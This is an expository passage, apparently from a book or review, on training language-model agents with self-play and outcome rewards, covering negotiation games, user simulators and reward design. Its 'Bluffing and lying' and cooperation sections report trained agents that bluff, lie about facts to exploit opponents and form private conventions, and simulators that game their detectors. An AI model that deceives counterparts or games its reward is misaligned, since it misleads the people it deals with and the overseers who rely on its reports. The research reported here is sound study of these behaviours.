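So the first player has a strategy that guarantees an average of at least $v$ against any opponent, and the second has one that keeps the first player's average from exceeding $v$. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each shape with probability 1/3. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, cite proofs that self-play finds optimal strategies in certain zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computation. An agent with such a strategy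 doesn't need to know how people play, because no opponent can push its average below $v$.

The guarantee fails when the players have to cooperate. Suppose two copies of an agent learn to drive by practising only with each other. They might settle on the left side of the road and never crash, which earns a perfect score, but the same agent would cause an accident in France, where people drive on the right. Driving on the right would have scored equally well in training, so the score did not favour the side that people use. Language consists largely of conventions like this, and two copies of an agent can score well with words that mean something only to them.

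### Deal or No Deal in 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook ran into this problem with a simple negotiation game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. If they can't agree, both get zero.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a small network to imitate them, and then trained it further to raise its score. When they let both sides learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. They therefore stopped training the partner after the imitation stage, and they updated the agent once on the human conversations after every four updates on the score.

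They also tried planning. Before each reply, the agent simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages, and sent the one with the highest expected score. The table lists the agent's average score before the other party's, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Against the simulated partner | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
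| Trained on score | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, with planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained on score, with planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training on the score helped the agent a lot against the simulated partner. With people, it lowered the agent's average score from 4.7 to 4.3 without planning and from 5.2 to 4.6 with planning. The combined score of agent and person also fell, from 10.5 to 9.3 without planning and from 10.6 to 8.8 with it. The trained agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but people walked away more often. The agents tended to repeat the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

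Pay may partly explain why players walked away. The workers who supplied the original conversations earned $0.15 each, plus $0.05 for a perfect score. If the later players had similar terms, they earned no more by accepting a poor deal than by walking away.

Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent pretended to want something worthless to it, a tactic that nobody had programmed or directly rewarded. One agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each, but opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it conceded the books and got its full 10 points.

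### Ten rounds of self-play with a language model

Liao and colleagues returned to the game with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and let both sides learn. In their version, the players exchange messages until one submits a private proposal listing the items she wants. The other must then submit one too. If the two proposals add up exactly to the pool, both players score, and otherwise both get zero.

They also varied how much a player cares about her partner. If a player's own items are worth $X$ points to her and the partner's items are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

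$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original, semi-competitive game. With $\lambda = 1$ both players want the highest total, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum.

One of the 2017 games had three books, three hats and a ball. Each book was worth 1 point to the agent, each hat 2 and the ball 1. For the person, the values were 2, 1 and 1. The person took the books and the agent took everything else, so under the original rules the agent gets 7 points and the person 6. In the cooperative game each gets the sum, 13. In the zero-sum game each gets their own score minus the other's, which is +1 for the agent and −1 for the person. If the person had also taken the ball, the cooperative reward would still be 13, but the agent's reward would fall to 6 under the original rules and to −1 in the zero-sum game.

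In each of up to ten training rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games. Every game produced two transcripts, one from each side, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the transcripts with above-average reward. The method selects whole transcripts and, unlike JOSH, doesn't search for better turns during a game.

At the start, the copies reached a deal in 6.8% of games, and the average semi-competitive score was 0.4. A transcript that scored one point was therefore above average, so the first filter kept games that ended in a deal, on almost any terms.

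Crowdworkers then played 1,175 games with models from different stages of training. This time they earned most of their pay from points, which were worth $0.20 each in the semi-competitive game and $0.10 in the cooperative one.

| Game | Score in self-play, before and after | Score with people, before and after | Deals with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.8, 4.9 | 13.3%, 76.5% |
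| Cooperative | 0.7, 12.1 | 4.6, 11.6 | 32.7%, 64.0% |

The untrained model did much better with people in the cooperative game because they had a reason to help it, for example by telling it what to propose. After training, the model outscored an untrained GPT-4, which scored 4.3 and 8.8 in self-play. The trained model's language stayed intelligible even though both sides had been learning. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a private code to develop, or that better language models may resist drift. But the cooperative score with people started to fall before the tenth round.

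### Better at finishing games, not at bargaining

The model improved mostly by following the rules and reaching agreement more often. Before training, it made invalid moves in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones. After training, it did so in under 1%. It also stopped inventing items that weren't in the pool.

Dividing the average semi-competitive score with people by the share of games that ended in a deal gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. Liao and colleagues also concluded that scores rose mainly because more games ended in a deal. Scores with people rose with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation vanished (−0.04) when they left out games without a deal. Even after training, only 49% of semi-competitive games and 38% of cooperative games with people ended in a division where neither player could gain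 without the other losing.

The most useful comparison for whether self-play can replace human data is a smaller one by Liao and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the 2017 negotiations between people. The model then scored 4.8 with people, about as much as after ten rounds of self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. The 300 conversations are demonstrations rather than preference labels, so this doesn't compare self-play with RLHF. But it suggests that self-play mostly taught GPT-3.5 what a few hundred human examples could also have taught it, and that the two work better together.

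Two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, couldn't start improving because they scored so rarely that the first round gave them too little to learn from.

### When self-play goes wrong in zero-sum games

Training failed in the zero-sum version, which is the one the guarantee could apply to. The guarantee isn't worth much in this game anyway. A player who always claims every item can't score below zero, because either the proposals clash or the partner has claimed nothing. Both players can do this, so zero is the best average that either can guarantee. If a deal has a winner, the loser would have done better to refuse it.

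Rewarding deals were therefore rare, and Liao and colleagues also had to keep agreed games that ended in a tie. The model then learned a private convention of submitting its partner's share of the items instead of its own. When both copies do this, their proposals still add up to the pool, but the proposals clash if the partner follows the rules. The deal rate rose in self-play, but in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without a deal. Results against GPT-4 did not improve.

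In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that self-play on other zero-sum games can stall even when the agents develop no private code. They trained small Qwen3 models on three games, including one in which players trade resources and whoever ends with the more valuable holdings wins. During ordinary self-play on this game, the training reward rose and the games got longer, but the models' win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell.

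The training method compares each result with the recent average for that role, so the agent stops learning once nearly every game ends the same way. The same thing happens when all eight rollouts in a group fail.

Wang and colleagues' remedy tracks a fast and a slow running average of the reward. When the two agree and the outcomes have become uniform, it raises the standard for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so unusual games count for more. In the trading game, this brought the four-billion-parameter model to an average win rate of about 32% against three commercial models, compared with 21% for the best existing method. Against GPT-5.1, the model won only 18% of games, with draws not counting as wins. Self-play has left these small models far below the level of the Go programs.

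### A buyer trained on prices

Bargaining over a price gives a more finely graded reward than winning or losing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a copy of the same model that was not updated during training. Each side had a private price limit and at most six turns, and the program blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

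If the buyer has budget $B$, the seller has cost $C$ and they agree on price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

with a floor of −1. No deal gives 0, and a badly formatted message or an offer above budget gives −1. One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered its whole budget and got a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30, for a reward of $26 / 32.76 \approx 0.79$. When the budget is below the cost, any purchase gives a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away.

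Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 512 negotiations per update, for 60 updates, and describe four phases:

- In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, and its reward rose.
- Until about update 20, its offers were so low that many sellers refused to deal. Conversations dragged on and the reward stopped rising.
- Over the next ten updates, the buyer opened slightly higher and sellers came back.
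- From update 30, opening offers fell again, but this time around 90% of possible deals still went through.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasive language. This is plausible given the transcripts, but they didn't test what happens to the price when the buyer can make offers without words.

| Buyer | Reward | Deals reached | Buyer's share of the gains in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
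| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |

The trained buyer did nearly twice as well as GPT-5.4, the best of the much larger models tested. Part of this lead depended on facing a familiar seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, but GPT-5.4 got only 0.18 as the buyer. The trained buyer also closed fewer deals there, 75% against 91%.

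This is better evidence than Deal or No Deal that an outcome reward can teach bargaining itself, because the buyer's share of each deal rose, not just the number of deals. However, the seller was a language model in every test, and the 2017 agents also beat their simulated partner easily before people walked away from them. The result with GPT-5.4 makes a similar failure less likely, but a person may react to an opening offer of $10 on a $70 product in ways that no language model does.

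### Bluffing and lying

The trained buyer got the cologne for $30 by writing "I can go no higher", although its budget was $56. The untrained buyer had truthfully said its maximum was $56. The seller also bluffed, claiming it couldn't go below $30. Liu and colleagues present the trained buyer's statement as a successful pressure tactic and did not measure honesty.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy or sell everyday goods, with its own profit as the only reward. They trained each role with GRPO and with a variant of it. A judge model that could see both sides' limits rated the agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest).

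Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the two limits and lowered the buyer's honesty by about 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the second algorithm, the average price was above what the item was worth to the buyer, so buyers would have done better not to trade. The untrained buyer, a weak model, sometimes accepted such deals, and no program blocked them.

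When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its higher prices but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. So the buyer's gains depended on what it wrote, which supports Liu and colleagues' account of their own buyer. The honesty scores are less reliable than the prices. A second model judge ranked the experiments almost identically but used a different threshold between misleading and lying, and the only human check was one researcher's ratings of 20 conversations.

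Models also deceive without such training. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests of five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, agents that knew the other side's limit scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. They gained little by misleading the other side, which got the larger share despite having less information. Bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) also deceived by default, and when the researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5 made its bids more deceptive but didn't win more often.

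Rewarding outcomes doesn't always make deception more frequent. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before training. Training on an outcome reward that favoured the business raised this rate by at most 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning that combined an outcome reward with an honesty objective cut it to 40%. The effect of outcome rewards on honesty therefore probably depends on whether lying earns more reward in the task, and on what else the reward includes.

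### What a higher score is worth

Any price between $23.24 and $56 for the cologne creates the same total gain of $32.76. At $30, the buyer gets $26 of that gain and the seller gets $6.76. At $56, the seller gets all of it. A buyer that improves its reward from 0 to 0.79 has therefore taken money from the seller without increasing the total gain. The agent's user may be happy with that, but society loses whenever hard bargaining destroys a deal that would have helped both sides.

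If sellers train their agents too, even the private advantage may disappear. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split, fewer deals went through, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

Users may not always want the highest score either. Liu and colleagues tested their buyer on a seller instructed to act sad and desperate, and the buyer earned a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. They treat GPT-5.4's lower reward as a failure caused by "artificial empathy". Resisting the seller's appeals was sensible here because the desperation was an act and the seller's costs hadn't changed. But the reward would have been the same if the seller really had been desperate, and some buyers would then prefer to pay more. Human feedback could pick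 up that preference, which the reward formula misses because it includes only the budget, the cost and the price.

### Learning to cooperate

A one-off sale also gives an agent no reason to protect its reputation. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, alliances matter but nothing forces players to keep their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) analysed online games between people and found that players who built rapport and explained their reasoning tended to gain more territory. The correlations were weak, at 0.20 and 0.18, and players who used these tactics also wrote more. Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with strategic planning, competed successfully against people at Diplomacy in 2022. Its developers used models trained on human data to keep it from drifting, so it isn't an example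 of reaching human level on game scores alone.

Repeating a game isn't enough to make models trained by self-play cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models on games in which each player gains by being selfish, but both end up worse off if both are. In one game, two players repeatedly split ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the players exchange messages before making their claims. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their claims.

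If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they let the player who values the coins more take them all, the average is 50, and both players score higher over many rounds. Models trained by ordinary self-play with GRPO both claimed all the coins, even after truthfully telling each other what the coins were worth to them.

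A model trained against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to reason only briefly, took a steadily larger share of the points, sometimes by making false statements. The game uses rock-paper-scissors hands to decide which player values the coins more. The trained model would claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

Rewarding each agent for the total, as in Liao and colleagues' cooperative game, produced an average of 49.9 points when these agents played each other. Against a greedy agent, however, they got 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which makes cooperation conditional. If $A_t$ is the agent's advantage at step $t$ and $B_t$ is its partner's, the method replaces $A_t$ in training with

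$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term and $\gamma$ gives recent steps more influence. When the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours moves that also help the partner. When it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training favours moves that hurt the partner. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad.

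These agents averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. A new model that trained against them to maximize its own reward learned to cooperate, because exploiting them didn't increase its reward. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. It also requires the partner's rewards during training, which a game provides automatically. With a real customer, someone would first have to find out what the deal was worth to her.

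## Tests with real people: simulated users and automatic rewards against human judgement

A simulated customer's instructions specify exactly what the customer wants, so a program can check whether the customer got it. Real customers don't come with instructions, and they may not talk to an agent the way a language model does. In Lewis and colleagues' negotiation game, training against a simulated partner raised the agents' score with that partner but lowered it with people. Two groups of researchers have now run *τ-bench* with people playing the customers. Their results provide evidence about both automatic parts of the training signal, the model that plays the customer and the program that computes the reward.

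### People in place of simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University gave 451 people in the United States the instructions that a simulated customer would normally get. Three people attempted each of the 165 original tasks, 115 in retail and 50 at an airline, which produced 495 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

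The table compares the people with GPT-4o, the simulated customer in ToolWOZ.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent requested a name and ZIP code, and "I am not sure" in reply to a question about which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered each question completely and politely and finished in three turns.

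Some simulators also disclosed more identifying details than people did. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, put an average of 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. People tended to get annoyed when the agent made mistakes, while simulators tried something else without complaining. No simulator used accusatory language as often as people did. These counts come from word lists and patterns, so they don't establish that each complaint followed an error.

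Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons into an index. If a behaviour has rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, their similarity is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)$, or about 48 out of 100. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other scores, which measure how closely the success rates match and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Stronger models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

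Instructing GPT-5-mini to be more realistic by revealing information gradually, pushing back and showing frustration didn't help much either. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people and showed no more emotion than before, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A developer who tested only with that simulator would see about 40% fewer failures than occur with people. Missing information probably explains part of the gap, since hiding some of the customer's sentences also lowered success in Bao and colleagues' experiment.

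The true gap may be larger, because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well. When they checked its judgements on 51 conversations, it had wrongly rejected six of the 40 good ones. If terse or difficult people were rejected more often, the remaining participants are easier to serve than the public.

### The reward and the customer's verdict

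After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 and 67% of those with a reward of 1. They judged the remaining 33% of conversations with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Combining these figures requires the share of conversations that earned the reward, which is almost certainly the 63.6% success rate. The comparison with simulators makes sense only if the same program scored both, and 63.6% is too low to be the participants' own approval rate, which has to lie between 67% and 70.6%. If so, the percentages give the following counts for 1,000 conversations.

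| | Judged successful | Judged unsuccessful or partly successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 426 | 210 | 636 |
| Reward 0 | 257 | 107 | 364 |
| Total | 683 | 317 | 1,000 |

The program and the customer agree in 533 of the 1,000 conversations, compared with about 550 if the rewards were shuffled at random. People's approval rate was 3.6 percentage points lower for rewarded conversations than for unrewarded ones, well within the margin of error of about eight points for 495 conversations.

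Learning the reward therefore gives about 0.001 bits of information about the customer's verdict, even less than the 0.007 bits in a preference label from a judge with 55% accuracy. With the customer's verdict as the standard, the quantity $J$ that Rad and colleagues used to predict whether training helps is

$$J = \frac{426}{683} - \frac{210}{317} \approx -0.04$$

With $J$ this close to zero, training on the *τ-bench* reward would do roughly nothing for customers' approval.

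Participants' ratings of the agent's efficiency, smoothness and overall performance also looked nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations didn't match the human ratings either. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

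### Which side was wrong

The reward is still useful because it catches errors that customers miss. A customer can't see the database, so if the agent tells her that her refund is on its way but sends it to the wrong card, she may leave satisfied, while the program correctly gives 0. She also doesn't always know the policy, so an agent can please her by cancelling a flight against the airline's rules. Cases like these, where 0 is the correct score, belong among the 257 conversations that people approved of and the program rejected.

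Some of the 210 opposite cases may not be real disagreements. Survey participants could answer that the agent couldn't complete the task because of a policy and had clearly explained this. Of the conversations with this answer, 81% earned the reward, so the refusal usually matched the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues treat policy refusals as a separate category, they report an association of 0.168 between the reward and the participants' answers (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1). If the refusals are among the 210, this value implies about 150 refusals per 1,000 conversations, roughly 120 of which earned the reward.

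More than half of the 210 would then be conversations in which the agent properly refused and the customer truthfully reported that she hadn't got what she wanted. Counting a well-explained refusal as a success raises $J$ to about 0.13, which is still weak but positive.

The participants were also playing a role. Someone who never owned the air purifier has little reason to check where the refund went, and she may misread her instructions and ask for the wrong thing. The second study with human customers, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), looked for such mistakes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

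| Responsible for the failure | With people | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Suppose the instructions specify the cheapest desk lamp, but the participant asks for a blue one. An agent that orders the blue lamp gets a reward of 0, even though the participant is content. In a real shop, that agent would have done its job, because customers normally want what they ask for. The program can mark this as a failure only because someone wrote down the customer's wishes before the conversation.

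Faulty answer keys are another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks and acknowledge that later audits found problems with both the tasks and the rewards. The 24 airline tasks that Princeton HAL removed make up about 15% of the tasks in the study, so they alone can't explain the result. If the program's verdicts matched the customers' on every other task, they would match in at least 85% of conversations rather than 53%. Undetected faults in the retail tasks could account for more of the gap.

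Someone would have to check a sample of the disputed conversations against the database and the policy to find out whether the reward or the customers are usually right. This is also human feedback, but it costs much more than a customer survey. Without that check, the study is good evidence that the reward can't stand in for customers' approval, but not that approval is the better measure of service. A developer who trained only on approval would also lose the reward's protection against wrong refunds.

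### Different customers, different success rates

Seshadri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simulated customers represent some groups of people less accurately than others. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks GPT-4o failed in all five trial runs to tasks it always solved. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

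Even the choice of simulator changed the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 8.9-point difference is larger than many of the training gains in the earlier experiments, so a developer who changes the simulator between tests could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

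With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on the 18 tasks, compared with 50.0% with simulated customers. The differences were larger for some groups of tasks, and in opposite directions. With people, the agent solved the "impossible" tasks 30.8% of the time, but solved tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of this. If the agent solves a task one time in five, it has a 33% probability of failing five times in a row, so it probably failed some of the hardest tasks in simulation through bad luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but that figure is based on only three tasks.

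The clearest differences were between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants under 35, the rates for India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between these countries could be due to chance.

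The agent's most common mistake was taking the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item or payment method. It did so in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English (SAE). Success rates with simulated customers also matched those with AAVE speakers much less closely, differing by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers. Because each dialect group consisted of people of one race, the study can't isolate the effect of dialect.

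An outcome reward can't correct for customers who never appear in training. The average reward may rise while the gap between groups stays the same or widens, and the training data wouldn't show it. Giving the simulator a typical name and a city reduced the mismatch for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

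Most of the simulated users in these studies were assistant models trained to be helpful and clear, which is poor preparation for playing a confused or impatient customer. To build better simulators, researchers have trained models on the users' side of real conversations.

Early specialized simulators sounded more like people but often lost track of their task. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with each of the four specialized simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following instructions.

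Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, rewarded a simulator for both staying on task and sounding human. A model judge checked how much of the user's goal the simulator had conveyed, and a small detector estimated whether a person had written its messages. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. The final simulator's conversations were both natural and faithful to the goal 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

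*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a simulator for passing as a particular person. A model judge compared the simulator's message with the real user's and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be real. Ratings above 5 earned no extra reward, because without this cap the simulator had learned to seem more human to the judge than the humans did. In a test with 360 people, participants picked the simulator's message over the real one 57% of the time in chats and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions.

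When an agent is trained on an outcome reward, it may matter more that a simulated user decides like a human than that it sounds like one. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between businesses and potential customers on a mobile app, where success meant that the customer left contact details. Real customers did so 51% of the time. When general-purpose models played the customers, the rate ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model. An agent rewarded for collecting contact details would get too little practice with refusals if it trained with the most agreeable model, and almost no rewards if it trained with the least agreeable. The researchers trained their own simulator to match both the customer's final decision and how the customer's interest changed during the conversation, which made its decisions more accurate than those of the other simulators they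 tested.

It is also hard to tell when a simulator is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of faults in simulators, such as approving broken work, forgetting the user's requirements or favouring one agent. They applied four existing sets of quality measures to sessions in which users and agents build things such as web apps. Three sets each detected five or six of the faults. The fourth, adapted from the Carnegie Mellon study, detected none, but it comes from customer service and may suit those conversations better. Their own measures detected all ten, but they designed these after seeing what the others had missed. Among the six simulators they compared, the one that behaved most like real users didn't rank agents the most accurately.

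### Agents trained against better simulators

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with a more realistic user simulator produces better agents. They trained the simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to show 13 inconvenient habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

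They then trained agents with GRPO, using either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and tested them in eight of *UserRL*'s environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes during training raised the average to 31.1. However, all nine test users were language models.

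*MIMESIS* also reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on *τ-bench* 63.6% of the time with real users and 82–84% of the time with leading commercial models playing the user. The Carnegie Mellon study reports the same 63.6% with real users, but its agent was GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than simulated users who are easier to serve.

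In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested trained agents with people. They trained copies of a small Qwen2.5 model against different user simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. Model judges scored each conversation, so the reward wasn't verifiable.

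Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at each turn the person saw replies from two of the assistants and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
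| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people could hardly tell the trained assistant from the untrained version. A test with the fine-tuned simulator would have given some warning, because there the assistant scored 72.9 while the other trained assistant scored 82.5. Using a stronger model to play the role didn't help on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

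A better simulator can improve results with real people, at least for small assistants and writing tasks. It is uncertain whether this carries over to booking agents. On the same benchmark, the choice of simulator did not significantly affect results in mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong regardless of how the user talks. A booking also has a right answer, but the agent has to learn it from the customer first, so how the customer talks should matter more than in mathematics. Suh and colleagues leave environments like *τ-bench* to future work, and neither of the studies with human customers trained an agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports better assistants after training with simulators, but it evaluated them with checklists rather than with people.

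The simulator that worked was trained on a large number of messages that real users wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, though nobody had to say which reply was better. People may write differently to an agent that understands them better, and training changes how the agent behaves. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest retraining simulators as the agent changes and collecting conversations from more kinds of tasks. This would bring back part of the recurring cost of preference labels.

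## Training experiments where success cannot be checked by a program

Suh and colleagues used model judges to score their writing assistants because no program can tell whether a personal statement is good. Advice, comfort, teaching and most explanation have the same problem. Instead of using a program, developers have mainly either rewarded the agent for improving a simulated user's mood or had a model judge grade its replies against written criteria.

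### Rewarding a better mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model at the technology company Tencent to comfort people. They used an existing test called SAGE, in which a language model plays someone who wants support. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, a student might want to talk about a failed exam while secretly hoping to hear that she hasn't let her parents down. The agent has to work out that hope from what she writes.

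After each reply, the model playing the student reasons about how the reply would make her feel, writes down her private thoughts, and updates a mood score between 0 and 100. It then writes her next message to fit the new mood. A list of revision tips might lower her score from 40 to 30, and a question about her parents might then raise it to 55. The conversation stops when she reaches her goal, when her score drops to 0, or after ten turns. The agent's reward is the final score divided by 100.

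The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 played the users in 500 scenarios. The researchers compared PPO with GRPO, and also compared agents that reasoned privately before each reply with agents that replied immediately.

| Agent | Average final mood | Ended at the top of the scale | Ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no private reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
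| PPO, private reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no private reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, private reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% |

The best agent came close to GPT-4o, and its score on a mathematics test barely changed. It improved less in everyday conversations on other topics, where its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9.

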